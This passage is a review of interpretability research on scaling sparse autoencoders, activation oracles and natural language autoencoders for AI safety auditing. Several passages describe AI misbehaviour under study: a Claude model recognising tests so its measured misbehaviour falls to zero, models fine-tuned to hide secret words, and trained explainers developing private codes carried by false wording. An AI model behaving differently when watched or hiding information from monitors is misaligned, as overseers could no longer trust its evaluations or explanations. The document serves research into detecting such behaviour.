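Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. Switching off a group of them raised the error much less than switching off a group of stable ones a quarter the size. But together they cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. Different sets of latents seem to describe that region equally well, just as positions on a map can be described with north and east or with north-east and north-west. When Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 artificial features in a two-dimensional plane, the individual latents reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

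Reconstruction also settles much earlier in training than the latents do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, they used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million activations, when only 17 percent of the latents closely matched those of the reference. At 50 million, 29 percent did. Even two full-length runs would probably not match perfectly, but a team that stopped training when the error levelled off would do so while the latents were still changing.

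A mathematical result also shows that equal error need not mean equal latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would learn nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents on each input. They prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reach the same accuracy while activating different latents. So even if every run learned the same dictionary, the runs might activate different latents on the same token.

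But low error and stable latents can go together. Nelson and colleagues also prove that the active latents are nearly identifiable if those that occur in the data are distinct enough and appear in sufficiently varied combinations. Their modified autoencoder was both more stable and more accurate than standard TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar benefit by pooling latents from several runs and building a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one of the same size.

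## Does lower reconstruction error make the tool more useful for safety work?

A language model usually performs better on reconstructed activations when reconstruction error is lower. But tests on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, give little sign that sparse autoencoders with lower error are more useful. Measures of usefulness are also much noisier than reconstruction error, and some don't work at all.

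### Two scores for one dictionary

To see how much a dictionary misses, researchers can replace a model's activations with the rebuilt ones while the model runs, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues did this with their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and scored the result in two ways. One score compares the damage with what happens when every activation at that point is set to zero:

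Loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The dictionary scored 98.2 percent on a scale where zeroing the residual stream scores 0. But zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, GPT-4 with reconstructed activations performed like a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

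Both figures can be right. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 10.0 when the activations are replaced with zeros. Recovering 98.2 percent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.14, an increase of 7 percent. But a language model's loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 7 percent increase can cancel the benefit of more than ten times the compute. If a dangerous ability appears only with the last tenfold increase in compute, the reconstructed activations may not preserve it.

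For a fixed number of active latents, the damage to the model's predictions followed a clean power law in reconstruction error as the dictionary grew, so a team could turn a forecast of error into a rough forecast of this damage. The relation did not hold when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents after training, and it does not hold across layers. In GPT-2 small, error drops near the end of the model, while the damage mostly keeps growing with depth. The first token of a text is by far the easiest to reconstruct, yet replacing its activation does unusually large damage.

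The loss and the reconstruction error are also averages over ordinary text, so rare failures barely affect them. Suppose a feature matters on only one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the model's loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too little to notice even if the feature is essential for recognizing deception.

### Perfect reconstruction without an explanation

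A dictionary can have almost no reconstruction error and still explain nothing. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a dictionary has 360 latents pointing in directions one degree apart, with one active at a time. Every activation is within half a degree of some latent, so the squared error is never more than 0.008 percent of the activation's squared length. But the active latent only gives the activation's direction, which the two original numbers already gave. The same is true of the infinitely large dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe as a limiting case, so lower error at a given sparsity level is not always better.

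They therefore tested their autoencoders for GPT-2 small in other ways. For the probe test, they collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answers in each task. For the explanation test, a program described each latent as a set of short token patterns, and they checked how well those patterns predicted when the latent was active.

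The ablation test switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the effects spread across the model's predictions for the next tokens. The measure of spread was the square of the summed absolute effects, divided by the sum of the squared effects. If three predictions change by 3, 0 and 0, the result is 1, and if all three change by 1, it is 3. Dividing by the number of predictions gives the share affected. This share was 10 to 14 percent for the autoencoders' latents and about 60 percent for single numbers in the residual stream.

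| Test on GPT-2 small | More latents in the dictionary (n) | More active latents per token (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent for a known concept | generally better | better at first, then worse |
| Explanation by token patterns | better | worse |
| Narrow effects when a latent is switched off | generally better | better, but worse at k = 512 |

The middle column is some of the best evidence that larger dictionaries are more useful. But the results for k show that lower error can come with worse latents. At k = 512, many latents are active on a large share of all tokens, and Gao and colleagues found them noticeably harder to interpret. The explanation test can also be misleading here, because a latent that is active almost everywhere is easy to describe.

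Explanations can also look better than they are as dictionaries grow. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covers all these cases but also predicts many activations that never happen. It still scores well on a test that mainly rewards finding every activation. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as latents become more specific.

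Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic call their training loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", which is interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but had little confidence that the loss was the best measure. In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic wrote that it had explicitly aimed its training improvements at lowering the loss and had not grappled with the fact that this was not the ultimate goal.

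### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical safety problem, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction.

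The researchers compared classifiers built on a few latents with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the raw activations. They expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with few inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe scored 0.999 on those prompts, meaning it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in 999 of 1,000 pairs.

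Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations, which shows directly what the reconstruction loses. The score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop would raise the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. So an average over familiar data can hide errors that matter for safety. A better reconstruction might reduce these errors, but it would only bring the probe back to the accuracy it has without an autoencoder.

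The experiment covers only one concept, harmful intent, and even a perfect autoencoder might have no latent for it if the model represents it as a mixture of many things. The researchers had also used autoencoder latents to find and remove flaws in the training data, which helped the linear probe. Still, Smith and colleagues point to similar results elsewhere, including work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

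### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. They mainly used Google's public autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained several ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the candidates. Because the test results played no part in the selection, the difference between the two test scores shows how much a practitioner would gain by having sparse autoencoders available.

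With plenty of good data, an autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the problems harder, because a good set of concepts should help most when data are poor. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much more common than the other, mislabelled up to half of the examples at random, or changed the language or style of the test prompts. On average, the autoencoder probes did not help under any of these conditions.

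Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a larger dictionary made relatively little difference to the probes, while more active latents per token improved them, even though both normally lower reconstruction error. A planner who used the width exponent to forecast better detection would have overestimated the improvement on these tasks.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, adds that newer autoencoder designs reconstruct better but brought no statistically significant improvement on these tasks. It also describes how a weak baseline can make autoencoders look useful. When a probe could use latents from every token in a prompt, it beat the baselines on 19.6 percent of the tasks, up from 2.2 percent with the last token alone. Once the researchers let the ordinary classifier use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

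### What happens to benchmark scores as dictionaries grow?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight tests. Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better results on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, reconstructed slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels.

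The researchers also compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents:

| Test | Most designs as the dictionary grows | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss recovered | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | better | better |
| Absorption of general features into narrow latents | worse | slightly worse |
| Removal of an unwanted correlation | worse | generally better |

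For the last test, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which a person's profession always goes with their gender. They then switch off the latents most closely associated with gender and check whether the classifier can still identify the profession. Larger dictionaries may do worse because they split a concept like gender among more latents. All sizes also trained for the same number of steps, so the largest may have been the least fully trained.

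A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on this last result. It checked six of the benchmark's measures by repeating them with different random seeds, following them through training, and applying three of them to artificial data with known features. The correlation test failed badly, giving a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. With some settings and designs, its scores also fell as training went on. Higher scores went with better recovery of the true features when the test switched off 10 latents, but with worse recovery when it switched off 50 or more. Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for 20, so their finding that larger dictionaries do worse on this test is weak evidence. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so the result for absorption still stands.

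The most reliable practical measure in the audit was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, but reconstruction error separated good from bad autoencoders more cleanly than any other measure. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores differed enough to distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers keep optimizing reconstruction error even though it isn't their goal. They can easily detect a 1 percent drop in error but can't distinguish an equally small gain in usefulness from noise.

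Noise could also hide a real link between reconstruction and usefulness, so a benchmark that finds no link is weaker evidence than it seems. But noise doesn't explain the large gap between linear probes and latents on harmful requests.

### Random baselines

Scores can also look good for reasons that have little to do with learning the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they restricted part of the network to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on predicting a concept from one latent. On a test of editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with the French language, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

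For fact editing, only the version whose latents could move some way from their random starting directions came this close. When the directions were fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, and explained variance was 0.58 instead of 0.85. Training the directions clearly helps on both measures. But fixing them barely changed the scores for predicting a concept, and made no difference at one sparsity level.

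Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match a few of them by chance, so a larger dictionary can score higher without capturing anything more about the model. A team that plots usefulness against dictionary size should therefore also plot a random baseline at every size and look at the difference between the two curves.

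### Scores for automatic explanations

To produce the most common interpretability score, one language model reads examples of text that activate a latent and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active on other text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much four such scores depend on choices that should not matter much, including which examples the first model reads, which model writes the description and how the description is phrased. It also varied the text collection.

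Together, these choices caused more variation in all four scores than the autoencoder's design did, for both subject models. For one score on Pythia 160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the autoencoder design for less than 7 percent. The text collection can legitimately affect the scores, since a latent for computer code may not be active in encyclopedia articles. But scores also differed between two similar collections of general web text.

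Average scores were much more stable than the scores of individual latents, so a team could still compare averages across dictionary sizes if it kept the whole procedure fixed. It could not combine averages from different papers into one curve. For three of the four scores, the ten best latents in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less, so a team should not rely on a single draw to choose latents for a safety monitor.

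Even when the average interpretability score is stable, the most important latents may be hard to explain. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme dictionary in which most latents represent particular pairs of words, while a small group of constantly active latents does all the reconstruction. The average latent would be easy to explain and the reconstruction perfect, but nobody would understand the latents that produce it. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. They also tried a training penalty that removed most of the very frequent latents and slightly raised the reconstruction error, but the weighted interpretability stayed the same or improved.

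### Where sparse autoencoders have helped

Most of the negative results come from tasks where the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. When Smith and colleagues inspected the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of them seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They aren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. An autoencoder for one model can also reveal such flaws in data meant for another.

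Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. One latent seemed to identify sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. Using other latents, they found that the AI texts in a collection of human and AI writing ended with a full stop more often. They eventually found the same problems with ordinary probes, but Kantamneni and Engels say this was considerably harder. They also think this alternative method would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data. They see this kind of exploratory work as the best current case for sparse autoencoders.

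Anthropic uses them for a similar purpose when it studies its own models, and in June 2026 called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, then look for latents that were active in it. These latents may indicate more general tendencies, such as apparent distress or awareness of being evaluated. The researchers can then use the latents to monitor other transcripts or to trace which internal steps led to the behaviour. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

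Anthropic also reports that this work remains unwieldy because even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic fellows therefore trained an autoencoder on the average activation over each conversation turn. For a turn of 500 tokens with 100 active latents per token, this reduces 50,000 activations to 100.

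One test used the open model Qwen 2.5 7B and a conversation in which the assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary latents mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent from the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Across many turns, picking the right turn out of ten was 95 percent accurate with the ordinary latents and 74 percent accurate with the averaged ones. But a language model judging which set described the turn more completely chose the averaged latents 77 percent of the time. A less detailed record can evidently be more useful to an auditor.

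Adjusting latents can also change a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues quickly found latents for profanity in GPT-2 small, and the model swore much less when they set one to a negative value. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet that influenced its outputs, but warned against concluding much from their existence. A model needs a concept of lying to understand a story about a liar, so the concept alone does not show that the model lies.

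Reconstruction error matters less for such edits because researchers can keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives the formula

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here x is the original activation, D holds the latents' directions, and z and z′ are the latent values before and after the edit. If the edit changes no latent values, x′ equals x, however poor the reconstruction is. But the edit cannot change anything for which the dictionary lacks a suitable latent. Simpler methods may also work better. The survey discusses a benchmark that tests how well an edit controls the language of a model's answer. A direction calculated from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one based on latents scored 42.3. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the researchers chose layers.

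Goodfire, an interpretability company, defends autoencoder probes in an account of its work with the technology company Rakuten on detecting personal information. It argues that most evaluations use clean, well-labelled data that change little between training and testing, and so may underestimate how useful the probes are in practice. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the criticism is reasonable for many benchmarks. It applies less to the two main negative results, since Kantamneni and colleagues tested wrong labels and changed prompts, and Google DeepMind's main test used unfamiliar jailbreaks.

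### Could usefulness have its own scaling law?

None of these studies fits a scaling law to a safety-relevant measure and then tests it on larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues come closest, with a relation between reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions. Their joint law forecasts a 29 percent drop in error between 131,072 and 16.8 million latents. That would cut the damage by 29 percent if damage is proportional to error, or by 49 percent if it is proportional to the square of the error. Either figure would be a forecast only of general language ability, and small gains in average loss are weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

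The practical tests cover too few dictionary sizes to establish a scaling law. Karvonen and colleagues compared three sizes, spanning a factor of 16, and some scores improved while others got worse. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries from about 16,000 to 1 million latents and found that size had little effect, which leaves little trend to fit. Scores with a maximum are also hard to fit because they stop improving while the autoencoder can still get better. In Chanin's artificial data, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on one probing task, though they differed considerably in how closely their latents matched the true features.

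A better candidate would be the accuracy a probe loses when it is run on reconstructed activations instead of the originals. This loss would be zero for a perfect reconstruction, and Smith and colleagues have already measured it for harmful intent. A team could measure it on unfamiliar prompts at several dictionary sizes, repeat the smaller runs, and use the resulting curve to predict the loss at the largest size. Chanin's tests suggest that the better probing measures can detect differences of about 0.01 in a single run, so a fall from 0.048 to 0.024 would probably be detectable.

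## What do the laws say about interpreting larger future models?

A forecast about future models extrapolates both to a larger dictionary on the same subject model and to a larger subject model with the same method. These two steps are easy to confuse, but the fitted laws cover only the first. OpenAI's joint law describes autoencoders for GPT-4, so using a larger dictionary size n in the formula gives a forecast only for GPT-4. A successor to GPT-4 could have a different exponent and a different floor.

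### The same method on a larger model

Gao and colleagues expected a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 to need a very large number of sparse features. When they compared models in the GPT-4 family at k = 32, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error and had a worse exponent. They report this result in one sentence and a plot, without giving the number of models, their sizes, or a formula for how the exponent changes. A planner therefore learns the direction of the effect but can't calculate its size for the next model.

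The size of the effect matters a great deal. If a successor to GPT-4 had a width exponent of 0.14 at k = 32 instead of 0.163, halving its reducible error would take about 140 times as many latents rather than 71. If training tokens grew at the rate OpenAI measured, the same reduction would take about 3,500 times the compute rather than 1,100.

The comparison may also exaggerate the problem, because it holds k fixed. A larger model has longer activation vectors and may represent more things at once, so 32 latents could be too few even with an excellent dictionary.

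Public collections of autoencoders could in principle fill this gap. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The study was not designed to fit a law across model sizes, and its collection is poorly suited to fitting one because the autoencoders for the 8B model cover only the first nine layers and the main analysis uses two dictionary sizes on the smallest model. Two other recent collections listed in the paper, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, might provide better data. A fair comparison would need the same relative depth and autoencoder design, as well as adequate training, at every model size.

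He and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens. For these, the dictionary with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than the one with 16,000. They suggest that the larger dictionary split features into less stable pieces. But they used the same training settings for all their autoencoders, so poor tuning could also explain the result.

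Zaher and colleagues came closest to a successful forecast across model sizes when they used curvature in Gemma 2 2B to predict width exponents in Gemma 2 9B. They still had to measure the curvature of the larger model's activations, so their method can save autoencoder training once a model exists but can't give a forecast years ahead.

### What larger dictionaries would cost

For a fixed subject model, OpenAI's trend for training tokens implies that a dictionary 64 times as large needs about 15 times as many tokens, and so about 950 times as much compute, to train fully. The average latent would then get less than a quarter as many training examples. That trend has to break at some size. If tokens had to grow in proportion to latents, the same dictionary would need about 4,100 times as much compute.

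A larger subject model also requires more compute. Each latent uses more per token because it encodes and reconstructs a longer activation vector, and the team has to run the larger model to produce the activations.

With as much compute as all of GPT-4's pretraining, OpenAI's compute law gives an error of 0.146 (0.09 + 0.056) for a single layer. The plotted runs used at most about a hundred-thousandth of that compute. The table compares this forecast with those of two other curves that match the published law at both ends of the plotted range and stay within 3 percent of it in between.

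| Share of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Published law (floor of 0.09) | Floor of 0.16 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent (end of the plotted runs) | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.190 | 0.203 | 0.181 |
| 1 percent | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| 100 percent | 0.146 | 0.178 | 0.120 |

All three curves leave a substantial error even with this much compute, but they differ widely in how much compute a given error requires. Reaching an error of 0.178 takes half a percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute under the published law, but all of it if the error floor is 0.16.

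In 2024 Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all the features in a model, across all its layers, would take much more compute than training the model. OpenAI's figures make this plausible. At the end of the range OpenAI plotted, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute produced a dictionary of roughly 10 million latents. A dictionary of a billion latents, the number of concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain, would take about 2,000 times as much, or 2 percent of pretraining compute per layer. Dictionaries for fifty layers would then take as much compute as pretraining GPT-4. This is probably an underestimate, because the dictionaries in the plot were not fully trained.

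Developers of larger models also have larger budgets, so the share of pretraining compute needed matters more to a planner than the absolute amount. Suppose pretraining compute rises tenfold, with parameters and training text each growing 3.2-fold. If the number of latents needed per layer also rises 3.2-fold, the share needed to cover every layer would be about 1.4 times as large. If the number of latents rises tenfold, the share would be almost ten times as large. Both figures assume that the model grows in depth and width together and that OpenAI's token trend holds. The forecast depends mostly on how the number of latents needed grows with model size, and nobody has published that relationship.

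### A better design can change the curve

Any such forecast assumes that the method stays the same. A planner who had extrapolated the older penalty-based design's curve in early 2024 would have been too pessimistic, because TopK's curve is steeper. TopK also did less damage to the subject model's predictions at the same reconstruction error. A new design can therefore change both the error a planner should expect and how much a given error damages the model's predictions.

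Results can also be unexpectedly bad, as with the dead latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary. More recent methods don't use a dictionary, so a law in n and k doesn't apply to them.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed, the researchers write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. Inside the oracle, they then add an activation v from the subject model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

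h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can handle activations of any strength. The training data combine questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the text just before or after the activations. The last task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much data for it as they like.

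Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. Training took only 10 hours of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on somewhat newer chips, for one with 70 billion.

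More training data usually helped, but the evidence falls far short of a scaling law. Of 12 combinations of model and test, 10 gave their best result with the full mixture of training tasks. Qwen3-8B also did better with 1 million examples than with 400,000, but two data sizes are too few to fit a curve. In a test of facts about fictional people, adding training tasks raised accuracy on the open models from about 5 to 14 percent. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, with no clear difference between training mixtures.

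*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds results for four training sets, from 200,000 to 951,000 question-answer pairs. Larger and more diverse sets improved the answers, but the largest was less than five times the size of the smallest. The method can also explain activations from a different model, including one whose activation vectors are longer than its own. If this works across large gaps in model size, the cost of the tool need not rise in proportion to the size of the subject model.

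An oracle can also look better than it is by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and answering from that, which tells an auditor nothing they couldn't learn by reading the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better unsupervised training task, but researchers have not yet found one that keeps raising capability with scale. Oracles also often guess wrongly, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. This is a serious weakness for a safety case, because a confident wrong answer could be worse than no answer.

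### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that still rebuilds activations but uses text in place of latents. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the subject model, and reinforcement learning rewards them for a close reconstruction.

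At Anthropic, the explanations became more informative during training on all three models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Before the release of Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Finding such cases is closer to a safety use than reducing reconstruction error is, but the audit findings are case studies and do not give a detection rate.

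The method still trains on reconstruction, so it inherits some of the problems of sparse autoencoders. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour as training went on, but also contained more unsupported details. A modified version that models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

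*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows how an explanation can be false and still allow accurate reconstruction. In an artificial setting with known facts, verbalizers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes when trained together, with false wording carrying information that the reconstructor needed. Reconstruction error would not reveal this, and two natural training changes did not fix it.

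Published results also provide little evidence about how the method scales with the subject model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses a baseline trained on one layer of Qwen3-8B. Both parts start as copies of the subject model, so each training step takes more compute as that model grows. But nobody has published a scaling law for how many steps a larger model needs or how good the explanations will be.

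Developers who fine-tune a model into many versions face a further cost. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbalizer for each version would cost more than the audit itself, so it applied existing verbalizers, unchanged, to 12 models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that verbalizers can be reused on lightly fine-tuned models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tested. One case does not establish a trend, but it is a reason to check whether reuse becomes harder as models get larger.

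### Building interpretability into the model

A newer approach is to train models to be interpretable from the start. The most complete scaling study of this approach is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, a company that trains such models. The models in the study have a layer of concepts just before the output. This layer contains over 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, a set of unlabelled concepts, and a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. Each prediction is an exact sum of their contributions.

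Madsen and colleagues trained small models over three orders of magnitude of compute, then used them to forecast the language modelling loss of a model with 8 billion parameters. A scaling law with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, 4 percent below the actual 2.72, while a straight line on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25. The sparse autoencoder laws lack this kind of test on a model larger than those used to fit them. However, this test was of a forecast of the model's language ability, not of how well people can understand the model.

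The researchers fitted four measures of interpretability itself to a formula like OpenAI's, in which each measure approaches a limit as compute grows. These included the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts and how well the words a concept promotes match its label. All four improved with compute. But the fits explained only 49 to 75 percent of the variation between runs, far less than fits to reconstruction error typically do, so forecasts for a single model would be rough.

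The fitted floors on the loss were also uncertain. For the type of model in the forecast, the floor was 1.94, with a 90 percent interval from 0.14 to 2.47. Adding the concept layer lowered the fitted floor from 2.66 to 1.94. This is more likely because the layer takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and raises their losses, which steepens the curve, than because interpretability makes an unlimited model much better at predicting text. Despite this uncertainty, the forecast of the loss was fairly accurate.

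Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow, while OpenAI found that larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct. Both can be right because they measured different things. OpenAI measured how much of an activation a fixed number of latents can rebuild in models trained without regard for interpretability. Guide Labs measured how well a model uses a list of concepts that its developers built into it. A larger model could use familiar concepts more cleanly and also contain many more that no one has listed. The Guide Labs results are useful only to a developer willing to train its models this way, and they don't predict how interpretable another company's conventional model will be.

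### Are dictionaries necessary?

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questions the need for a dictionary. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most individual neurons are understandable without a second network. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activity were counted separately. Only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable, with neurons in the smaller versions covering coarser concepts.

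If this is right, the forecast that interpretability will cost more than pretraining would be much too pessimistic, because a team could study the neurons the model already has. But the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how heavily the researchers weight weak activity. Naming a neuron's job also doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce deception. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work well reasoned but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

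Anthropic also developed the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from intermediate layers with one linear map per layer. According to Anthropic, an improved version from October 2026 more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens's accuracy does not depend on dictionary size, so the autoencoder laws cannot be used to forecast it either.

### Forecasts and changes of direction

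The laboratories' plans have changed faster than the scaling laws could be tested. Amodei's 2025 goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is due in less than a month. Anthropic now uses interpretability in audits and investigations of real incidents, but by its latest account, this work is well short of reliable detection. In the December 2026 priorities update, Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors based on activations. Amodei's wider forecast of an "MRI for AI" by some point between 2030 and 2035 has not yet come due.

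In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025), Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain why they changed direction. They write that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and progressed more slowly than they could have because they judged progress by reconstruction and sparsity. They had lowered the reconstruction error but did not know how low it needed to be, or how to tell from the error what the tool could do. They no longer consider reducing it a good research target and now prefer tasks with a clear link to a safety goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

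Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0 percent, partly because the model recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler ways of finding such a direction. A forecast of reconstruction error would not have helped predict this result.

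The DeepMind team still values sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery and accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time. Google has also released the Gemma Scope 2 collection. A critic replying to Smith objects that researchers can rarely predict how a major scientific advance will become useful, so demanding near-term results could steer them away from the most important discoveries. The objection to the team's research strategy is fair, but it gives planners no more reason to rely on a predicted date for such a discovery.

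Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction during 2026. Lindsey says the team now focuses on monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less.

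Anthropic now lists natural language autoencoders first among the methods on its interpretability team's page, though it was still using sparse autoencoders in June 2026. A plan for a model due in two or three years would therefore have to forecast both which tools its auditors will use and how well each will work, but the published laws describe only one of those tools.
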